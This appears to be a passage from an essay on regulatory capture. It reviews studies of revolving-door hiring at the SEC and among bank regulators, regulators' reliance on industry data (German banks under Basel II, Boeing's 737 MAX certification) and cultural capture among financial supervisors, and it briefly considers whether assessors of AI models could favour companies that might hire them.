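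Lawyers who later joined law firms obtained higher damages in the cases that involved any, but did not differ on the other two measures, criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. The type of firm they joined mattered more than whether they left. Lawyers were tougher if they went on to firms that often defended clients against the SEC. A move from the median to the 75th percentile of this specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive. These firms should have gained the most from an SEC lawyer's favours, so the result fits the human capital hypothesis better.

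A good lawyer might win larger cases and attract better offers without working any harder to impress employers. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for each lawyer's education and experience and by modelling the decision to leave. They also note that if ability alone explained the result, able lawyers who left for other kinds of work should have been tougher too, and they were not. Either explanation makes it less likely that job prospects weakened enforcement on average.

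Some evidence suggested favour-seeking. Among the lawyers who went to specialist firms, those based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, achieved weaker results on some measures but not all. So did those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, where getting a job may depend more on contacts.

The largest gap in this evidence is that it begins after the SEC has filed charges. Suppose a lawyer has ten possible cases, drops three that would trouble a prospective employer's clients, and prosecutes the other seven hard. The records contain only the seven, so she looks strict. The SEC does not publish the names of those it investigated but did not charge, so deHaan and colleagues tried an indirect test. They looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which are difficult to drop, on the theory that a lenient lawyer would have to bring milder charges instead. They found no difference,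 which is mildly reassuring. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, examined how the study measures incentives and oversight, and the findings depend a good deal on these choices. For instance, deHaan and colleagues could not use victory in court as a measure because 93% of the cases settled.

The evidence on bank supervision is about when people changed jobs, not about particular decisions. Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US federal or state bank regulators. For each state and year, they counted severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a practice and the removal of deposit insurance. More staff left for banks when enforcement was harsh, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. More people also joined the regulatory agencies at those times.

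This counts against a simple trade of jobs for leniency across the sector, but not against favours in individual cases. Banks in trouble with their regulator need someone who understands how the regulator works, and they may well hire the most lenient of its former staff. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence cannot rule out distortions at this level. Their clearest finding is that retention fell. About 88% of the people who entered bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who entered two decades later did, and better-educated staff left sooner.

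*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied executives and directors of US financial firms between 2001 and 2015 who had once worked for a financial regulator. A firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced such a hire. The rise alone does not show whether investors expected favours or better management. In the following quarter, however, the firm-specific part of its share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its mean, and the firm borrowed less relative to its size. The fall in risk did not appear when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it.

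Shive and Forster found little evidence of lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could observe only public enforcement, so they conclude that any exchange of favours is "not flagrant". The main weakness is the inference that hiring a former regulator makes a firm safer. A board that has already decided to reduce risk, perhaps because its regulator demanded it, may hire a former regulator as part of the same plan. The hire would then be a result of the change rather than its cause. The study also does not examine what each recruit decided while still in government, so a recruit whose new firm became safer may still have been a lenient regulator.

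Results for agency heads are similar. Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 US federal agencies from 2000 to 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% went there afterwards. Under heads with revolving-door careers, agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year, with a total dollar value 486% higher. They also issued longer and more complicated rules, as one would expect if officials were making their own expertise more valuable. However, presidents do not choose agency heads at random, and an administration that wants vigorous enforcement may pick people with industry experience to carry it out. The comparison controls for lasting differences between agencies and for changes common to all of them in a given year, but not for an administration's plans for a particular agency at a particular time. A few very large penalties can also make up most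 of a dollar total.

### Safety inspectors in nursing homes

Most of this work concerns money or patents. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied inspectors of Australian nursing homes, who are much closer to the usual idea of a safety guardian. It found that capture consisted of three attitudes that did not necessarily go together: identification with the industry, sympathy with the problems that homes face in meeting standards, and a lack of toughness.

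Makkai and Braithwaite found that inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to favor less tough enforcement, while those who hoped for an industry job tended to identify and sympathize with the industry. But neither inspectors' careers nor their captured attitudes explained much about how tough their actual enforcement was. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on an inspector's background, and that it would be a mistake to ban hiring from or into the industry.

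The link between ambition and sympathy could run either way. An inspector may grow sympathetic because she wants a job in the industry, or want the job because she already likes the people who run the homes. The weak link between sympathy and enforcement is the more important finding for a safety body. Procedures and colleagues may have restrained sympathetic inspectors, or the measures of enforcement may have missed small concessions, such as a fault that an inspector mentioned in conversation but left out of the report. In either case, a survey showing that guardians sympathise with an industry would not establish that they are approving things they should refuse.

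### After the official has left, and before the recruit arrives

Former officials can influence an agency even if they were scrupulous while they worked there. Between 2001 and 2010, over 400 former SEC employees gave notice that they intended to represent an outside party before the commission, according to *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023). The study examines how the revolving door affects SEC staff's comment letters on company filings.

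Influence of this kind is hard to separate from the effects of legal skill. If companies with former SEC lawyers had an easier time with the staff, their filings might have needed less correction, because good lawyers prevent mistakes and answer questions convincingly. An advantage found mainly among lawyers who had left the agency recently would suggest fresh contacts or current knowledge of its methods, since general legal skill should not fade so fast.

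Inside knowledge can also defeat an inspection directly. Former staff of the board that inspects US auditors joined the accounting firm KPMG and tipped it off about the board's inspection plans. This was misconduct rather than ordinary advocacy, but it shows what recently departed staff may offer a new employer. A guardian that relies on surprise tests is more vulnerable to such departures than one that publishes its whole procedure.

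The evidence on regulators recruited from the private sector is mixed. The former industry managers in the nursing-home study had less tough attitudes. But in a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the others. Agencies often temporarily bar recruits from decisions about a former employer. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) examined indirect connections between SEC reviewers and the companies whose filings they review. The University of Texas presented the work in 2026 as evidence that such connections weaken oversight. Toynbee nevertheless told Blumberg, in *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, that recruits from industry have practical knowledge and can concentrate on high-risk areas, though they can also be biased.

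### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the officials had different things to offer future employers. A patent examiner deals with a law firm whose client wants the patent, and a grant helps the firm justify its fees, so leniency directly benefits the examiner's future employer. When an SEC lawyer wins a large penalty, the defendant suffers, but the opposing law firm still gets paid and has seen how capable the lawyer is. Toughness does that firm little harm and may make the lawyer more attractive to hire. If SEC lawyers usually went to work for the companies they prosecuted, the same toughness would do much more damage to their job prospects.

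It also matters whether officials can guess who their next employer will be. The credit analysts favoured only the firms they were about to join. The patent examiners were also lenient towards nearby firms that might have hired them, though less than towards the firms that did. Someone who could end up at any of a thousand firms has little reason to favour one of them, and more reason to build a general reputation for skill. An offshore inspector at the Minerals Management Service who sought a job with a firm he was inspecting knew exactly which firm might hire him.

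Officials are also likely to be less lenient when other people can check their decisions. Patent examiners work largely alone, and supervisors often approve their decisions without much scrutiny, whereas SEC staff work together and several levels of the agency review their work. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, describe the research on ordinary SEC staff as inconclusive and focus instead on the leaders of its divisions, partly because these leaders have more power to shape an outcome. Visibility does not prevent leniency entirely. Credit ratings are public and rival agencies rate the same companies, yet analysts still inflated ratings slightly. The effect may have been modest because a large departure from a public benchmark is harder to defend than a small one.

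The methods differ too. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare an official's decisions, including refusals, about a future employer with those about everyone else. Lucca and colleagues observed flows of people between whole sectors. Those flows could look reassuring even if every official had favoured one firm, so they are weaker evidence on whether guardians favour their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann's patent study is the best test of that question, and it found favouritism. The size of the effect may not carry over to decisions about whether a product could kill people, where officials have more to fear from being wrong. But the conditions that seem to have produced it are fairly common: a known future employer that gains from approval, and a decision that one person largely controls.

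### Reading a record of hires, including hires by AI companies

Lists of former officials in industry jobs attract attention because they are easy to compile. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2025), in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, checked 6,430 directors and executive officers of the companies in the S&P 500 share index. They found 495 who had worked in government before taking their current jobs, or 7.7%, spread over 298 companies. Only 128 of the 495 had stayed in the sector where they had previously worked. The military and the Federal Reserve supplied the most, while few or none came from the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. (A count of directors and executives will miss an inspector who takes a middle-ranking job, so this does not show that safety agencies have no revolving door.)

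Such a count shows that some people could have done a future employer a favour, but not that any of them did. The same caution applies when officials leave the US government for AI companies, and what they did in government matters a great deal. A policy adviser may have helped write a strategy on research funding or chip exports that suited the whole industry. Many colleagues will have worked on it, elected leaders will have approved it, and the adviser's sincere views could explain both the policy and the new job. The prospect of a job may still have influenced the adviser, but there may be no decisions about individual firms to compare for signs of it.

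Someone who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities is in a position more like the patent examiner's. The tests concern a particular company's product, and a finding may delay its release. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the assessor can guess where her next job might be. That may give an ambitious assessor a reason to be lenient, but these companies also need people who are good at finding faults in models, which gives her a reason to be thorough. Which motive prevails would depend partly on whether a company would hire her to test its models or to deal with her former colleagues.

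A convincing study of an assessor who went to work for a company she had assessed would compare her findings on that company's models with her colleagues' findings on the same models, and with her own findings on other companies' models. It would also need the date when talks about the job began and a record of the tests she chose not to run or report. With so few assessors and companies, even complete records might not give a clear statistical answer. A list of names and new employers has none of this information, but an agency can use it to decide which past assessments to look at again.

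## Cognitive capture through dependence on the industry's information

A guardian with nothing to gain and no prospect of a job in the industry can still begin to approve products it would once have refused. Under the decision rule described earlier, a cautious guardian blocked a product when it estimated the chance of harm at 0.8%, but would have approved it below 0.5%. If the estimate comes from the company seeking approval, the company can change the decision without changing what the guardian cares about.

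The economist Willem Buiter brought the idea to wide notice at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium with *Central banks and financial crises* (2008). He accused the Fed of "cognitive regulatory capture" by Wall Street. He had been using the phrase for some time, according to Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008). He thought officials had absorbed the industry's objectives, interests and view of reality "as if by osmosis", and did not claim that banks had bribed or blackmailed anyone.

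Part of Buiter's evidence was that the Fed had cut interest rates by 3.25 percentage points in a year, including 0.75 points at an unscheduled meeting after European share prices fell. Banks had told the Fed that their troubles would badly hurt the wider economy, and he thought they were exaggerating. But he acknowledged that falling share prices can also reflect real news about the economy. His revised paper is dated 14 September 2008, the day before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The recession that followed suggests the banks' warnings were more accurate than he allowed.

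Buiter's point about collateral has held up better. When the Fed lent to securities dealers against assets that were hard to sell, it accepted the value that each dealer's clearing bank put on them. The European Central Bank set its own values, though he complained that it kept them secret.

Engstrom (2013) notes that scholars call it both "cognitive" and "cultural" capture when an industry persuades regulators to think as it does. Buiter's definition also covers both, since it includes officials' objectives as well as their beliefs.

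### How a firm's figures become the guardian's estimate

Suppose a company tests a machine 1,000 times and it fails dangerously 8 times. The company has already chosen what to measure. It may have used trained operators in mild weather because those tests were cheaper, so nobody knows the failure rate for untrained operators in a storm. In some industries, including US offshore drilling, firms have also helped write the standards that define an adequate test.

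The company then decides what to submit. Its engineers conclude that four of the eight failures came from misuse and leave them out, so the failure rate in the application is 0.4%. Their judgement may be defensible.

The guardian can check the arithmetic, ask for any records it knows about, and repeat some of the tests. If it repeats 50, it has a 67% chance of seeing no failures when the true failure rate is 0.8%, and an 82% chance when the rate is 0.4%. A clean result is therefore almost no help in deciding which figure is right. Telling the two apart would take thousands of tests, and often only the company has the equipment to run them. An outside assessor of an AI model may see only what the developer allows, and so can have even less to check.

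A company is more likely to catch errors that hurt it than errors that help it. If its engineers wrongly count a failure, the company stands to lose money and somebody will look again. If they wrongly exclude one, nobody has much reason to question the result. Suppose they make ten mistakes in each direction, and the company catches eight of those that hurt it but only two of those that help it. Two unfavourable mistakes and eight favourable ones remain, so the estimate is biased towards approval even though nobody lied.

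To correct for bias in the industry's information, a guardian needs to know the size of the bias, but it can usually guess only the direction. If it knew that firms always reported half the true risk, for example, it could double their figures.

### Too much material and too few people to read it

A firm can also influence the estimate by supplying more information than others can digest. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture. She argues that neither Congress nor the courts require participants in US rulemaking to filter what they submit, and that participants have incentives to send too much. In a shorter version of the article, Wagner (2011) adds that some of the legal doctrines responsible were meant to make agency decisions more transparent. Instead, they encourage participants to overwhelm the agency with complex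 material, which makes its decisions obscure to everyone except well-informed insiders.

Long filings burden outside groups far more than the companies that submit them. Suppose that a company files 10,000 pages, mostly from documents it already has. At 20 pages an hour, a patients' group would need 500 hours to read them, about a third of a year's work for its only scientist. The group will probably skip most of the pages, and the guardian will hear detailed objections only from the company. Even if every page is accurate, the guardian's estimate of the risk shifts in the company's favor, because the company's specialists have challenged each assumption that makes the product look dangerous and nobody has challenged the assumptions that make it look safe.

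An agency's capacity matters even when firms do not overwhelm it with documents. Nolan McCarty (2014), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, argues that when the subject is complex, an agency short of expertise has to rely on the firms it oversees. He starts from the debates on financial reform after the 2007 crisis, in which some reformers wanted to break up large banks or restrict the products they could sell. Supervisors need less understanding to apply such rules than to apply one that depends on how risky each bank's portfolio is. Mark Calabria likewise names simplicity as the first defence against capture, because special interests have most influence when regulators need the industry's help to understand an issue.

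A simple calculation, which is not McCarty's own model, shows why this reliance can be sensible from the guardian's point of view. Suppose that its staff, working alone, would put the chance of harm at 0.8%, and that the firm puts it at 0.4%. If the guardian gives the firm's figure a weight of λ, its own estimate in per cent is

p = 0.8 − 0.4λ

The cautious guardian approves once p is below 0.5, which happens when λ exceeds 0.75. As products become more complex, the staff's figure becomes less reliable, so a guardian trying to be accurate should give the firm's figure more weight. Unless the guardian also allows for the firm's interest in a low number, it can raise λ above 0.75 even though each step of its reasoning is correct.

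### What happened when banks' own estimates began to count

Banking provides unusually good evidence of this lean because banks' estimates of risk can be compared with actual defaults. Banks must finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Before 2007, German banks needed roughly the same capital for most unsecured company loans, however risky. The international Basel II rules then let a bank use its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year, and required less capital when the estimate was low. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

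In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied what followed. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data chose the new method, but these were the largest and accounted for about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not yet for others.

| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet matter |
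|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans that the banks described as safer defaulted more often. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew they were riskier. In every year, the default estimates used to set capital requirements were below the actual default rate, while the other estimates were about right or slightly too high.

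The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues compared the default probabilities that banks estimated for the same company in the same year. Estimates that determined a bank's required capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. The gap also grew with the benefit to the bank. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company, and the errors were largest for the loans labelled safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

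The supervisors' checks did not prevent this. The models that determined capital were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers perfectly while estimating every probability of default at half its true value, so a supervisor who tests mainly the ranking will find the model satisfactory.

The underestimation was greater for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. The banks were therefore not simply lowering their estimates for old loans. One possible explanation is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers, which no supervisor could verify. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud.

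The study does not show what individual supervisors believed, and some may have distrusted the banks' estimates. Their distrust would have made little difference to the capital required, since the rule based the requirement on those estimates either way.

### Boeing, the FAA and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its work. Under a system it introduced in 2005, a company can run a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. Before that, the FAA appointed such employees itself and dealt with them directly. Boeing's unit did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

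The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down in those conditions. In its final form, MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

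The majority staff of the House transportation committee found in their final report of September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Simulator training would have cost Boeing money, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required it.

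In March 2016, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could operate at low speeds and move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In the same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked those training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

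He learned about the extra power later that year but still did not tell the officials. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

Other official inquiries put more emphasis on the FAA's inability to notice problems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign regulators, reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved in the work to assess it independently. Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function, so an official who read only one could not see how the parts worked together. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. In a 2016 company survey obtained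 by House investigators, 39% of the members who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Indonesian investigators confirmed the weaknesses in MCAS but also blamed a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and failings by Lion Air's maintenance staff and crew.

Missing information does not fully explain the FAA's decisions. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and assumed that pilots would recognise the fault now that it had warned them. A similar assumption had just failed. The House investigators also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. Those managers had the engineers' advice, so something else may have influenced them.

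In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, required the FAA to approve the people who serve in a company's unit, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. In 2019, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults.

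*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, says FAA officials tried to return this power to Boeing in 2023. According to the post, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA did not go ahead.

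From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality whichever was in charge. On 20 July 2026 it returned the whole task to Boeing for both models. The FAA still inspects and audits the production line. In 2025 it had renewed the authority of Boeing's unit for three years.

The alternating weeks were a better test than the three inspections, because both sides were judging similar planes from the same factories. But the comparison cannot reveal a fault that both sides miss, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them. The inspectors were also checking whether each finished plane matched an approved design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so even a perfect check would have passed it. The decision does not let Boeing approve on its own the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10,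 which are still awaiting certification.

### Why a guardian still needs the industry's information

The company that built a product usually knows most about how it can fail. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers, and argues that the agency cannot reproduce Boeing's engineering organisation. The figures are rough, but nobody disputes the imbalance. If the FAA tried to redo all of Boeing's analysis, it would approve new, safer planes much more slowly, and airlines would keep flying older ones in the meantime.

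Even slanted information can be worth having. Suppose every application is for a product like the earlier one, with a benefit of 100 and a possible harm of 10,000. Half are for safe products with a 0.2% chance of harm, and half are for dangerous ones with a 1.4% chance. Without the companies' data, the cautious guardian sees only the average risk of 0.8% and blocks everything, so the public gains nothing.

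Now suppose that the data label every safe product correctly but also label one dangerous product in four as safe. The average risk among products that look safe is 0.44%, so the guardian would approve them even if it knew about the deception. For every 100 applications, 50 safe products bring a net gain of 80 each and 12.5 dangerous ones a net loss of 40 each, for a total gain of 3,500, compared with 4,000 if the data were honest. But if each dangerous product did a net harm of 320 instead of 40, the losses would cancel the whole gain from the safe products.

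### Telling learning from capture

A guardian may lower its estimate of a risk because it has learned from a company or because the company has captured it. Errors that consistently favour the industry are evidence of capture. If honest errors were equally likely to favour either side, at least nine in a set of ten would favour the industry only about 1% of the time.

Known errors are a biased sample, because wrongful refusals are much harder to see than wrongful approvals. Even a perfectly fair guardian's known mistakes will therefore be mostly wrongful approvals. The errors in the MAX case nearly all favoured Boeing, but investigators examined that plane because it had crashed.

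The German bank study avoids this problem by comparing predictions with outcomes for all loans, whether or not they went wrong. It also compares estimates that saved the bank money with estimates for the same borrower that did not. Honest ignorance should produce similar errors in both. A guardian could apply the same test by checking whether a company's predictions are more optimistic in its applications than in documents it has no reason to slant, such as internal repair budgets.

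Serious accidents are usually too rare to check a risk estimate against the number that occur. Among 250 approved products, a risk of 0.4% would lead to one disaster on average and a risk of 0.8% to two, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two risks with any confidence. The assumptions behind an estimate are easier to test. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but a simulator result had contradicted that assumption six years before the first crash.

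## Cultural capture through identity, status and relationships

The FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own engineers had enough information, but they had to decide whose judgement to trust. Cultural capture influences such decisions through shared identity, deference to status and personal relationships. It does not require a reward or misleading data.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, uses cultural capture to explain why US regulators relaxed so many rules on banks in the two decades before the 2008 crisis. Many officials seem to have sincerely believed that freer markets would serve the public, and Kwak asks why they found one side of a contested argument so convincing. He does not claim that their behavior always met Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because the banks' position was often a plausible view of the public interest at the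 time.

### Identity

People trust members of their own group more, even when the group means very little. When experimenters sort strangers into arbitrary groups, participants give more money to their own group and punish its members less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than officers in other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. A regulator belongs to several groups at once, perhaps as a civil servant, an economist and a former banker. Kwak argues that a regulator's decisions depend partly on which of these groups she identifies with at the time.

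Before 2008, US banks had four main federal regulators, and none had consumer protection as its primary job. Their staff could easily think of themselves as stewards of an efficient financial system. In 1992 a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulated national banks, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest, so Citibank's fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

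An official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will readily accept that a single national rule makes credit cheaper, while one who sees herself as a defender of borrowers will be more doubtful, even if both want ordinary people to be better off. The case does not prove that identity was decisive, and Kwak accepts that the regulator may simply have interpreted the statute in good faith.

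He also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator that employed them.

### Status

People also defer to status that has nothing to do with the question at hand. In one experiment, researchers named some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Finance had real status before the crisis. It was rich and glamorous, and at one point it attracted 40% of the Princeton graduates who went straight into work.

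Finance also had academic prestige, which mattered when regulators had to decide whether banks could use value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. These models estimate a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. The old international rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Famous economists supported the theory behind the new models, though nobody had tested it properly in practice. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between the old rules and the new models. An expert's endorsement is often a good reason to accept a theory, but Kwak suspects that regulators also gained some prestige by adopting the most advanced one.

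Academic prestige seems to have given influence mainly to people who confirmed what other prestigious people already thought. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy.

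Profits can have a similar effect. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015), the record of a hearing on capture, Senator Sherrod Brown quotes a Fed supervisor who said a bank was "very hard to challenge" because it had been earning four to five billion dollars a quarter. This deference was partly awe and partly reasonable, since steady profits are some evidence that a bank is sound. But some of the banks' profits before the crisis came from risks that supervisors should have questioned.

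### Relationships

It is harder to act against someone you know and will meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could see her, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. Supervisors of the largest banks also worked near people they would see again, because their agencies typically gave them desks inside the bank. Even an official who would never take a job in banking may want to avoid daily arguments.

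Timothy Geithner ran the New York Fed from 2003 to 2009, and The New York Times reported that his calendars for 2007 and 2008 included lunches in banks' dining rooms and dinners at executives' homes. The economist Joseph Stiglitz told the paper that the people an official associates with can shape his outlook, until he thinks that what is good for Wall Street is good for America. The head of the New York Fed has to talk to bankers, especially in a crisis, and the calendars don't show whether those conversations changed Geithner's mind.

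But borrowers and depositors had far less access. In early 2011 the chair of the US derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

### How a decision changes without any payment

The cautious guardian in the earlier decision rule refused a product because its benefit of 100 was less than twice the expected harm of 80. Suppose she comes to identify with the company's engineers. She now feels the effect of a delay on them more keenly than the risk to strangers, and her caution weight falls from 2 to 1.6. Suppose she also admires them enough to give their risk estimate of 0.4% the same weight as her own staff's 0.8%, so her estimate becomes 0.6% and the expected harm 60. The result is now 100 − 1.6 × 60 = 4, so she approves the product without any private gain.

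Kwak thinks cultural capture can last longer than the influence of a bribe. An official who favours an industry for money would switch sides for a better offer. Someone who holds a view partly because people she admires hold it may not know why she holds it, so neither money nor a good counter-argument easily changes it. Cultural capture can also make self-interest more comfortable, because an official who hopes for a job at a bank need not feel like a hypocrite if she comes to believe that what banks want is good for everyone.

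### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure the effect of identity. They sent an anonymous survey to all the financial supervisors at the Dutch central bank, where they both worked, and at the Netherlands' financial markets authority. Their analysis covers 254 people, who had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial industry before becoming supervisors.

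Veltrop and de Haan asked supervisors to rate, from 1 to 7, six statements about how much they identified with the financial sector. These included whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult and whether they usually said "we" when talking about it. The average score was 3.2. To measure performance, the researchers asked supervisors how their boss would rate their work, and the average was 6.1 out of 7.

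Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it somewhat more. After adjusting for how strongly supervisors identified with their agency and the supervisory profession, Veltrop and de Haan found that those who identified more with the industry rated their own performance lower. Each standard deviation increase in identification with the industry was associated with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in self-rated performance, or about 0.12 points on the seven-point scale.

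Without the adjustments, the correlation was only −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. People who felt close to the industry also tended to feel close to their own profession, and closeness to the profession went with better performance, so the two associations nearly cancelled out. Professional identity also seemed to protect supervisors. The estimates imply that performance fell by 0.37 standard deviations among those whose professional identity was one standard deviation below average, but by only 0.03 among those one standard deviation above.

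The survey did not measure leniency, which is what matters for capture. Its performance questions were about whether supervisors carried out their duties, and a lenient supervisor with a lenient boss could score well on all of them. Each supervisor gave both ratings at the same time, so a self-critical temperament could have affected both. Feeling unsuccessful might also lead supervisors to identify with the industry they came from, rather than the reverse. Veltrop and de Haan report no response rate, so the respondents may not have been typical.

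They also found no sign that identification fades with years in the job, so they doubt that rotating supervisors would help. But they compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through their careers. The nursing-home study is another reason for caution, because it found that inspectors' sympathies explained little about how they enforced the rules.

### Whether people notice their own bias

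Unlike surveys, experiments can assign people to a side. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them to audit its accounts, and they accepted its accounting 29% of the time. The other half read that an outside investor had hired them, and they accepted it 21% of the time. The auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, so they were probably more suspicious than usual.

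The next experiment put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same description of a company for sale. Each adviser gave an opinion that both clients could see and a private valuation that only the experimenter would read. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Although bias in the private valuation could only lose them money, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

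The advisers knew they were biased but greatly underestimated how much. On average they rated their bias at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuation by only about $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for roughly $1 million of the gap of nearly $8 million between the two groups' valuations.

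How the advisers were paid did not significantly affect their private valuations. A third experiment varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, while others spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. The bias appeared again, but closeness had no significant effect on it. The experiments therefore show that taking a side distorts judgement, but they are weak evidence about friendship, since a short chat is a poor substitute for years of working together. Unlike real auditors, the advisers also risked no punishment for a wrong answer. Some may have repeated their public opinion in private to be consistent.

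A safety guardian does not formally work for the company she oversees, but she may start to think like its adviser if she and the company solve problems together. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, described supervisors who fell into working with a bank this way when they should have enforced the rules. A supervisor who starts to think like an adviser cannot fully correct for it by trying to be objective, because she will not know how large a correction to make. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

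### The Beim report on the New York Fed

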